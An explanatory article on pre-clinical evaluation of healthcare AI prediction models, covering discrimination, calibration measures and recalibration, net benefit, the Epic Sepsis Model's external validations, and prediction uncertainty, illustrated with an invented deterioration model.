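# Explainability and calibration work on healthcare AI before clinical evaluation

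## What is done before clinicians use the system

A healthcare AI system is software that has learned from the records or images of past patients and gives an output about a new one, such as the chance that someone on a ward will soon need intensive care or the likelihood that a kidney on an ultrasound scan has a blockage. Pre-clinical work is the building and testing that developers do before this output can influence anyone's care. Drug developers use the same term for laboratory and animal studies, but pre-clinical work on software doesn't involve animals, and clinicians can take part in it. Explainability work aims to show people why the system gave a particular output and how it works in general. Calibration work checks whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a system gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should turn out to have the outcome.

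### From past records to a randomised trial

A hypothetical hospital wants early warning of patients who are about to get worse. Its developers build a typical model that uses routine data, such as vital signs and blood tests, to predict the risk that a patient will deteriorate during the stay. They fit the model to past records, compare versions of it on other past records, and keep a final set, called the held-out data, untouched until the model is finished. The held-out data contains 10,000 admissions, and the patient deteriorated in 500 of them.

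A model that performs well on held-out data moves to a silent trial, in which it runs on current patients but the people treating them do not see its output. Researchers then run a small live study, in which some clinicians see the output for the first time, to learn whether they can use it safely and how it affects their work. Finally, in a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients or wards to receive the system or not, and compare outcomes between the groups to see whether it helped.

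Pre-clinical work ends when someone treating the patient can see the output. This definition includes silent trials, even though their patients are in the hospital at the time, but excludes a live study with three doctors. Programmes divide the path differently. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a three-stage version from Toronto, in which model development is followed by a silent trial and then prospective clinical evaluation. The team's model looked for obstructed kidneys in infants' ultrasound scans. It did well on held-out scans but flagged every kidney as obstructed in its first silent trial. No patient was harmed, because nobody treating the infants saw the predictions.

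Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, want clinicians on the development team from the start of the project. By "pre-clinical" they mean only that the work precedes clinical evaluation or deployment. Many decisions that look technical are medical, such as what counts as deterioration, which patient groups to check separately, and how many false alarms a ward can tolerate. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, add that developers have to learn who makes each decision and when, and at what point staff collect each piece of data. The result of a blood test ordered because a doctor was already worried means something different from a routine result, and the database may not record why the test was ordered.

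### Ranking patients and deciding when to alert

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and there is a way to understand it without drawing any curve. Pair each of the 500 patients who deteriorated with each of the 9,500 who did not, which makes 4,750,000 pairs. Then count the pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher predicted risk:

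AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that 3.8 million pairs were in the right order, if there were no ties. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Clinicians can't act on a ranking alone, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the system alerts. The invented hospital sets it at 15%, three times the average risk of 5%. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 3 of every 20 patients exactly at that threshold will deteriorate. Choosing 15% therefore means judging that reaching those 3 is worth 17 unnecessary visits. Alerts for patients far above the threshold will be right more often. A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert, but lowers specificity, the share of other patients who don't. Accuracy alone is nearly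 useless here because a model that never alerted would be right about 9,500 of the 10,000 admissions, or 95%, while missing every patient who deteriorated.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, but a patient whose predicted risk was 24% would fall to 12%, below the alert threshold, so the system would not send an alert.

The Toronto kidney model shows that a model can have a high AUROC and still have low specificity at its chosen threshold. The clinicians on the team agreed to set the threshold for 90% sensitivity, since a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. On held-out scans the model reached an AUROC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. In the silent trial the AUROC fell to 0.50. Kwong and colleagues then corrected the way they prepared the images, and the AUROC on the same silent-trial scans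 rose to 0.84, but specificity was only 26% with the threshold again aimed at 90% sensitivity. The model now caught nearly every obstruction but wrongly flagged about three in four unobstructed kidneys, compared with three in ten on the held-out scans.

### "Validation" and "clinical evaluation"

Machine-learning teams and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, use "validation" to mean different things. For a machine-learning team, it is usually a step in building the model, in which the team tries out settings on a "validation set" and keeps the best. In the FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), validation comes much later and means objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The agency tells companies not to use the word for training and tuning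 in their submissions. It groups those activities under "development" and reserves "test data" for data that play no part in development. The guidance is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

Both senses can appear in one paper. Kwong and colleagues set their threshold on a "validation set", which is the tuning sense, and also describe the model as "prospectively validated" in the silent trial, which is much closer to the FDA's sense. A reader who sees "AUROC 0.90 on validation" should therefore check whether the team had already used those patients to choose the model. If it had, the figure is probably too high.

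Researchers generally use "clinical evaluation" to mean a study in which clinicians use the system on real patients. The Medical Device Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, instead defines it as a planned and continuous process of gathering and assessing clinical data to verify that a device is safe and performs as intended. Under the regulation, a study with human subjects is a "clinical investigation", which is one possible source of those data. The legal process can begin during development, and guidance from the European Commission (2022) has a section on clinical evaluation "undertaken for the development of a medical device".

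The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) covers software in its non-binding *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR)/Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020). According to OpenRegulatory's summary, the guidance requires that the output have a valid link to the medical condition, that the software process its inputs accurately and reliably, and that use of the output achieve the intended purpose in the target population. Manufacturers typically meet the second requirement with their ordinary verification and validation results, according to the Johner Institute's *Clinical evaluation of software*. A European company can therefore be well into its "clinical evaluation" before any clinician has seen a prediction.

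However, results on past records do not automatically count as "clinical data", because the regulation limits that term to information from the use of a device. A European Commission proposal would widen the definition and let manufacturers support safety and performance with non-clinical methods such as computer simulation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The European Parliament's health committee has since backed most of the proposal, with changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

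### Transparent design and operable design

Reporting guidelines already exist for early live studies (DECIDE-AI) and for the protocols and results of trials (SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI). They assume that the system arrives with its explanations and technical checks in order. Bakumenko and colleagues wrote their proposal for the stretch before that, where they found little practical advice on what a team should build and verify. They sort the work under two principles. Transparent design covers interpretability and understandability. Operable design covers calibration, uncertainty and robustness. For the deterioration model, the components would look roughly like this:

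| Component | A question about the model | What the team can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Why did this patient get a risk of 22%? | A ranking of the inputs that moved this prediction most |
| Understandability | How does the model turn a record into a risk? | A description of its structure, its training data and its known limits |
| Calibration | Do about one in five of the patients given 20% deteriorate? | A comparison of predicted and observed risks |
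| Uncertainty | How far can staff rely on the number for this patient? | A measure of uncertainty, and a rule for when the system gives no output |
| Robustness | What happens if a blood test is missing, or the patients change? | Tests on incomplete records, later years, other hospitals and separate patient groups |

Under the proposal, a team may use any explanation or calibration technique that suits its model, provided it tests the result and writes it down.

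The terms used here for transparency come from Combi and colleagues, who define explainability in medicine as the overlap of four characteristics. Two of these are interpretability, which is how far a user can intuit what led to a decision and so predict what the system will do, and understandability, which is how far a user can find out how the system works. In practice, a user may need one without the other. A nurse answering an alarm in intensive care needs to connect it with the vital signs on the screen, which doesn't require any knowledge of the model's internals. An analyst who later reviews a year of alarms to find out what caused some odd ones does need that knowledge.

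Usability, the third characteristic, is how easily someone can learn to operate the system, prepare its inputs and read its outputs. Usefulness is whether the system meets a need the user actually has. Combi and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts readmission within 30 days of surgery. Its mathematics is known, and it also works at other hospitals. But if its predictions depend on factors like gender and zip code, which no one can change, it may do nothing to reduce readmissions.

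Usability and usefulness depend on the user and the task as well as the software, so a development team cannot claim them in advance. To measure usability, users have to try the system and then, for example, fill in an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Usefulness takes longer to measure because it means following how, when and why people use the system, including the workarounds they invent when it doesn't fit their work. Since two of the four characteristics therefore cannot be established before user studies, Bakumenko and colleagues avoid the word "explainability" for pre-clinical work and say "transparent design" instead.

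The division between work done before and after clinicians use the system is not clean, because interpretability and understandability are also defined by what a user can do. A ranked list of inputs does not prove that a tired doctor can intuit anything from it. Before user studies, a team has an interpretability artifact, which is built to help people see why the model gave an output but has not yet been shown to do so.

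The four characteristics don't cover the operable half; Combi and colleagues treat reliability as part of robustness. The argument for keeping the halves together comes from *What Clinicians Want* (2019), for which Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. Each heard a scenario about an imaginary tool. In the intensive care version, an alarm warns of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient the clinician had not thought was at risk.

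The clinicians wanted to know which variables a prediction was based on, both for the individual patient and for patients in general, so that they could compare the basis for the prediction with their own judgement. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. They liked the idea of seeing similar past cases for diagnosis, but not in intensive or emergency care, where they had little time. They saw a certainty score on the output as "a sort of explanation that complements the output result". Some suggested that the system should report a result only when it was very certain, which would also reduce the number of alarms.

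If clinicians read the certainty score as part of the explanation, a wrong score misleads them just as a wrong list of reasons does, and a team that refines the list without checking the score leaves part of the explanation untested. This seems right, but the evidence for it is thin. The ten clinicians were a convenience sample, most already knew clinical machine learning well, and all worked in acute care at one children's hospital. Bakumenko and colleagues also overstate the finding when they write that clinicians see calibration as part of explanation. The clinicians talked about certainty scores and too many alarms, and Tonekaboni and colleagues inferred from this that calibration needed work.

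The proposal as a whole is a synthesis of earlier literature and includes no tests on real projects. It calls for studies that follow several development projects over time to find out whether teams that work this way move into clinical use more easily. It also acknowledges that a small team may not manage every component, but gives no guidance on which ones to do first.

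## Calibration: whether predicted risks match what happens

A small team can reasonably start with calibration, because checking it requires only the risk the model predicted for each patient and whether the patient then had the outcome. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite systematic reviews showing that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

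Poor calibration can do harm even when a model ranks patients well, as two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease show. On the records of 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the traditional treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 as candidates for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

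### Predicted and observed risk in four bands

The developers at the invented hospital sort their 10,000 held-out admissions into four bands by predicted risk, then count how many patients in each band deteriorated. They calculate the expected number for each band by multiplying its number of patients by their mean predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Expected events | Observed events | Observed risk | Gap (points) |
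|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 90 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 5–15% | 2,500 | 8% | 200 | 125 | 5% | 3 |
| 15–30% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 125 | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| Above 30% | 500 | 56% | 280 | 160 | 32% | 24 |
| All | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 500 | 5% | 3 |

The model predicted 800 deteriorations, but 500 happened. It overestimated risk in every band, most of all in the top one, where the average predicted risk was 56% but about a third of patients deteriorated.

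A common way to squeeze such a table into one number is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the patients:

ECE = sum over bands of (patients in band / all patients) × |mean predicted risk − observed risk|

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.1 × 7.5 + 0.05 × 24 = 3.0 percentage points, or 0.03. The top band's 24-point error adds only 1.2 points to the total because the band holds 5% of the patients, even though these are the patients the alarm is mainly for. A reader who saw only the ECE could not tell that the error for them was so large.

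The ranking is decent. Observed risk rises with each band, and counting patients in the same band as ties gives an AUROC of 0.79.

A model can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. For example, if a model gives every patient a risk of 5% and 5% of them deteriorate, it predicts 500 events, 500 happen, and its ECE is zero. The model is still useless, because every pair of patients is tied, which makes its AUROC 0.5, and with a threshold of 15% it never sends an alert.

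### Four levels of calibration

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguished four increasingly strict senses in which people call a model calibrated.

**Mean calibration** requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. The invented model fails this, at 8% against 5%.

**Weak calibration** also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate on average. The calibration intercept and slope measure it.

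**Moderate calibration** is the everyday definition: among patients with the same predicted risk, the share who have the event equals that risk.

**Strong calibration** requires the predicted risk to match the observed rate for every combination of predictor values. Suppose 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate, but the rate is 10% among younger surgical patients and 30% among older medical ones. The model is moderately but not strongly calibrated at that predicted risk, because its prediction is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

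Anyone who has to tell an individual patient their risk would want strong calibration, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. The model would need exactly the right mathematical form, including every nonlinear effect and interaction between predictors, and no one knows that form or whether it exists. A model fitted to a finite sample fits some of the noise, which tends to make its predictions too extreme. The measurements also contain errors that can differ between hospitals.

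A team also could not check for strong calibration, in which predicted risks match event rates for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues ran simulations with just four predictors of three values each, giving 81 possible combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the event rate could only be 0% or 100%. They also fitted a model of exactly the right form to 10,000 patients and tested it on 10,000 more, but the event rates still scattered around the ideal line. The match looked near perfect only with 10 million patients for fitting and another 10 million for testing. Real models have continuous predictors such as blood pressure, so there may be as many combinations as patients. Aiming for strong calibration can also do harm by leading a team to build a model too complex for its data.

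Teams usually aim for moderate calibration. They can go somewhat further by checking calibration separately in particular groups of patients. Weak calibration is too low a target, partly because an ordinary logistic regression automatically achieves it on the data used to fit the model, even if the model is poor.

### Intercept and slope

The standard check for weak calibration, called logistic recalibration, fits a small regression to the finished model's predictions:

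logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the predicted risk, Y is 1 if the patient had the event, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For perfectly calibrated predictions, a is 0 and b is 1. The guide to the CalibrationCurves package on CRAN, the public archive for the statistical language R, gives the formula with working code.

The slope b can be estimated from the lowest and highest bands in the table. Between them, mean predicted risk rises from 2% to 56%, an increase of 4.13 in logits (from −3.89 to 0.24). Observed risk rises from 1.5% to 32%, an increase of 3.43 (from −4.18 to −0.75). Dividing 3.43 by 4.13 gives a slope of 0.83. Fitting all four bands gives the same slope, with an intercept a of −0.90.

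A slope below 1 means that predicted risks differ more between patients than the outcomes justify. Usually this makes high risks too high and low risks too low. The invented model also overestimates risk overall, so its low risks are too high as well, but by much less. Its predicted odds are too high by a factor of about 1.3 in the bottom band and 2.7 in the top band.

A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, usually because of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data as if they were real. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. Predictions that are too high or too low overall more often result from differences between the places where a model is built and used, for example when a team builds a model at a university hospital with many very sick patients and then uses it at a hospital with fewer.

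Papers also report a "calibration intercept", which is easy to confuse with *a*. To calculate it, the analyst fixes the slope at 1 and finds how far all the predictions must shift together to match the overall event rate. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. The invented model's calibration intercept is about −0.62.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of blocked coronary arteries in patients with stable chest pain. It was built on data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predictions were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63).

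### Calibration curves and single scores

Two numbers can't describe every kind of error. For example, a model might be right at low and high risks but wrong in the middle, where the decision threshold may lie. A calibration curve plots observed risk against predicted risk, so perfect predictions fall on the diagonal. The simplest version plots one dot per band. A smoothed version estimates how the event rate changes across the range of predictions, typically with loess, which fits many small local regressions, or splines, which join short curves end to end. Smoothing avoids arbitrary band edges, but the analyst still has to choose how much to smooth.

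ECE depends on the choice of risk bands, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide band. Suppose half the patients in a band have a predicted risk of 16% and an observed risk of 10%, while the other half have a predicted risk of 28% and an observed risk of 34%. The predicted and observed risks for the band both average 22%, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

Narrow bands can instead make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because each band holds fewer patients. In a band of 100 patients whose true risk is 20%, the observed share will differ from 20% by about 3 points on average through chance alone. ECE ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out across bands. A perfectly calibrated model tested on ten bands like this would have an ECE of about 3 points, the same as the invented model, whose errors are not due to chance.

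Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. After they recalibrated it, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.017, which falls outside its own 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050. They computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the patients, and each resample probably added noise that ECE counted as extra error.

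Curves also need many events. In the 2016 simulations, one model had a slope of 0.75 when tested on 100 patients and 1.00 when tested on 10,000. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without for the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve. At an event rate of 5%, 200 events require about 4,000 admissions. The invented hospital has 500 events, which is enough for a curve, but the 12.5% in the third band still has a 95% interval of roughly 10.5% to 14.5%. These minimums are rules of thumb, and the 2019 paper says researchers still need to work out how to adjust them for rare outcomes.

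Pooling data from several hospitals provides more events, but a pooled calibration curve can look good even when predictions are badly calibrated at individual hospitals. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, studied ADNEX in 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. The share of tumours that were malignant ranged from 16% to 72% between hospitals, and the mean predicted risk from 10% to 53%. The paper proposes curves with a band showing where a new hospital's own curve might plausibly fall, which a hospital considering a model would want to know.

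The Brier score takes a different approach and compares each prediction with what happened to that patient:

Brier score = average of (p − Y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is hard to interpret alone, because predicting the average risk for everyone already gives a low score when the outcome is rare. Predicting 5% for everyone scores 0.0475. The invented model scores 0.0462 if everyone in a band is assigned the band's mean predicted risk, which is less than 3% better. Replacing each band's prediction with its observed risk lowers the score to 0.0426, about 10% better than the constant prediction, so miscalibration had cancelled most of the improvement the model could have given.

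### Ways to recalibrate a finished model

Recalibration adjusts every prediction with a correction curve without changing the model. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the curve is. The table shows how four of them would change the invented model's mean predictions if the team fitted them to the four bands.

| Method | What it fits | 2% becomes | 8% becomes | 20% becomes | 56% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
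| Intercept updating | One shift | 1.1% | 4.5% | 11.9% | 41% |
| Temperature scaling | One stretch | 1.2% | 5.8% | 17% | 57% |
| Platt scaling | A shift and a stretch | 1.6% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 33% |
| Isotonic regression | Any rising set of steps | 1.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 32% |
| *Observed risk* | | *1.5%* | *5%* | *12.5%* | *32%* |

Intercept updating adds the same amount to every logit. Because it estimates only one number, it needs the least data and can hardly overfit. It suits a model that moves to a hospital where the outcome is more or less common but the predictors work the same way. In the invented model, it corrects the total predicted risk but not the spread of the predictions, so the top band is still predicted at 41% when the true rate is 32%.

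Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks. It divides the logits by one number, the temperature, which the team picks to make the predictions fit a separate set of patients as well as possible. A temperature above 1 pulls risks towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. The method needs little data and rarely overfits, but with a yes-or-no outcome it can't change a prediction of 50%. That does little harm when a classifier is overconfident in both directions, but the method suits a rare outcome poorly when the predicted risks are too high overall. For the invented model, the best temperature is about 0.87, which improves the low bands slightly but raises the top one from 56% to 57%.

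Platt scaling fits a shift and a stretch together. Platt designed it to turn the raw scores of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into probabilities. Applied to the logits of predicted risks, it is the same as logistic recalibration, with a and b now used to correct the predictions as well as to diagnose them. It works well in this example, lowering an original prediction of about 27% to 15%, so patients originally predicted between 15% and 27% would no longer trigger an alert. The minimum of 100 events for estimating the slope is also a sensible minimum for fitting Platt scaling. Even with plenty of data, the correction can be wrong if the errors don't follow the S-shape it assumes.

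Isotonic regression assumes only that observed risk should never fall as predicted risk rises. It orders patients by predicted risk and, wherever the event rate falls, merges neighbours until it no longer does. If two equally large groups had observed risks of 6% and then 4%, both would become 5%. The method can correct errors of almost any shape given enough data, but it overfits badly when data are scarce, especially at the ends. If the one patient with the highest prediction happened to deteriorate, it would assign a risk of 100% to every future patient at or above that prediction. Its perfect row in the table is unremarkable because it fitted four values to four observed risks.

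None of these methods can improve how the model ranks patients by risk. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, and the others leave it unchanged. If the model has missed an important predictor, the team has to refit it, which takes more data.

Whichever method it picks, the team has to fit the correction on patients the model did not train on, then test it on a third group of patients. The invented hospital's table breaks this rule because it uses the same 10,000 admissions to find the error, fix it and judge the result. A fairer test would fit the correction on half of the admissions and check it on the other half, with about 250 events in each.

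### Net benefit

Whether any of this matters on the ward depends on which patients end up on the other side of the decision threshold. Net benefit measures that. It counts the patients the alerts correctly find and subtracts the false alarms, at an exchange rate set by the threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At the hospital's threshold of t = 15%, the weight t / (1 − t) is 0.15 / 0.85, or 3/17, so each unnecessary visit offsets 3/17 of the benefit of finding one patient.

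Before recalibration, everyone in the top two bands triggers an alert. That is 1,500 patients, of whom 285 deteriorate and 1,215 do not:

(285 − 1,215 × 3/17) / 10,000 = 0.0071

Now suppose the team replaces each prediction with its band's observed risk. The third band drops from 20% to 12.5%, below the threshold, and only the top band still triggers alerts. That leaves 160 true positives and 340 false ones:

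(160 − 340 × 3/17) / 10,000 = 0.0100

A net benefit of 0.0100 is equivalent to finding 100 deteriorating patients in 10,000 admissions with no false alarms. Net benefit is 0 if the model never alerts and −0.118 if it alerts for everyone.

The recalibrated system is better by the hospital's own stated values, though a clinician might well object that it misses 125 deteriorating patients whom the old one caught and that its sensitivity falls from 57% to 32%. Finding those 125 patients took 875 unnecessary visits, or 7 for each patient found, and the hospital had said it would accept about 5.7. If the staff still want to find them, then 15% was the wrong threshold and they should lower it, perhaps to 10%. Calibrated risks let them debate the threshold using percentages that match how often patients deteriorate. Recalibration added no new information about any patient, and raising the threshold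 on the old predictions to 30% would have produced the same alerts.

The same arithmetic explains why moderate calibration is enough to aim for. Alerting for a group of patients with event rate r changes the net benefit by (r − t) / (1 − t) per patient, which is positive when r is above the threshold t and negative when it is below. If the model is moderately calibrated, every patient who triggers an alert belongs to a group whose event rate is at or above the threshold, and everyone else belongs to a group whose rate is below it. Moderate calibration therefore guarantees that the alerts do no worse than alerting for nobody or for everybody, while weak calibration does not. Van Calster and colleagues prove the guarantee formally and describe it as ensuring that decisions based on the model will not be harmful.

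"Not harmful" has a narrow meaning here, because the proof takes the outcomes as given and assumes that the threshold reflects the harm of a false alarm. But predictions can change outcomes once doctors act on them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies and still be well calibrated after deployment. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, and those patients do poorly because they went without it, the predictions will look accurate.

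### What the STRATOS review recommends

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (December 2025) reviews 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that produces statistical guidance for observational studies, and follows the 2024 preprint that contains the ADNEX test. The review recommends that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event. The preprint recommends a smoothed calibration plot and a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the whole range of thresholds that clinicians might reasonably choose.

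The reviewers judged each measure by two tests. It should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can't on average score better than the right ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or explicitly weigh the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures passed both tests and 14 passed one. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning and combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, failed both.

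The ADNEX data show why properness matters. The 894 women in the test had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so recalibration raised the predictions and more women crossed the recommended 10% threshold for advanced surgery. The ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but classification accuracy dropped from 79% to 69%. Accuracy weights a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally, while a 10% threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times worse. A team that chose between the two versions on accuracy would therefore have kept the miscalibrated one. Net benefit at this threshold rose only from 0.443 to 0.444, so recalibration made little practical difference there.

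ECE, the calibration slope and the Brier score are all classed as acceptable but not essential. The objection to ECE is that it conceals the direction and nature of the errors, as it does for the top band at the invented hospital. If anything, the preprint's table overrates ECE by listing it as "strictly proper", which means that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. But a constant prediction equal to the event rate also achieves a perfect ECE of zero.

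The review is expert guidance illustrated with one dataset, so it doesn't show that teams who follow it build more useful systems. But its argument is mostly mathematical, and its advice to plot the calibration curve is hard to dispute.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a hospital model that performed worse outside its developer's own tests. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. That version was a form of logistic regression with fixed coefficients that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review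 and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent validation of the model in hospitalised patients. They assessed it once per hospital stay, against a definition of sepsis based on the one US hospitals use for quality reporting. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert score of 6, it identified 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients who reached that score had sepsis.

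Results from later studies varied widely. The meta-analysis pooled three of them, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that several of these tests showed poor calibration as well as poor ranking. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help much. When another team counted only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

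Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The second version is better at ranking patients by risk, but a given score still doesn't mean the same thing at every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. With cut-offs set this way, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

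Dutta and colleagues examined calibration directly in a silent trial at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern US. They compared the second version's scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 encounters.

| Definition of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research; the model's training target) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
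| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The definition with the best AUROC has the worst ECE. All three ECE figures would fit if the scores, read as percentages, averaged about 8% and were too high throughout, since they would then exceed the three event rates by about 5, 6 and 7 points. Reading the scores as percentages is a little unfair to Epic, because they aren't supposed to be literal probabilities. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, but a clinician could easily read a number between 0 and 100 that way. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the updated model still has "relatively poor calibration". It provided net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm, and no more than half of even the highest-scoring patients had sepsis.

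Evidence that the alerts help patients is still limited. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that found a possible improvement, with fewer deaths from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But the study compared periods before and after the change and had a high risk of bias. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

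## Uncertainty about a single patient's prediction

Calibration is checked on groups of patients, so a model can be well calibrated while its prediction for one patient remains very uncertain. A patient at the invented hospital has a recalibrated risk of 12.5%. The figure comes from the third band of the held-out data, in which 125 of 1,000 patients deteriorated. It describes that group well, but nobody can tell from it whether she will deteriorate, or whether the model would have given her the same risk if the team had trained it on a different year's records.

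*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a truly individual risk does not exist, because every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose a patient is 72, has kidney disease and is recovering from hip surgery. Her risk might be 6% among patients of her age, 4% among hip patients and 11% among patients with kidney disease. Each figure can be correct for its group. By choosing a model's predictors, a team also chooses which group to compare her with.

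### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the available information does not determine the outcome. Two patients with identical records can fare differently, yet even the best model would assign them the same risk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. If the hospital's records include only a few patients with sickle cell disease, the prediction for the next one is close to a guess. Bakumenko and colleagues want teams to identify the source of uncertainty because high aleatoric uncertainty means the case is ambiguous and the patient may need further evaluation, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason for the system to give no output.

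The usual calculation compares the predictions of several versions of a model. It uses entropy, which is 1 bit for a risk of 50%, where the outcome is hardest to guess, and 0 for a risk of 0% or 100%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Total uncertainty = H(average prediction)

Aleatoric part = average of H(each prediction)

Epistemic part = total uncertainty − aleatoric part

Suppose four versions of the model all give a patient a risk of 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because the versions give the same prediction. For another patient they give 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%. The average is again 50% and the total 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits count as epistemic. A screen that showed only the average would show 50% for both patients.

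### A missing laboratory result

The distinction is harder to apply when a test result is missing. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk without knowing their blood lactate, which can be high when tissues are short of oxygen. Among similar patients, a quarter have high lactate and a 50% risk, and the rest have normal lactate and a 10% risk, which averages 20%. More records from patients without the test would leave the prediction at 20%, but measuring this patient's lactate would change it to 50% or 10%.

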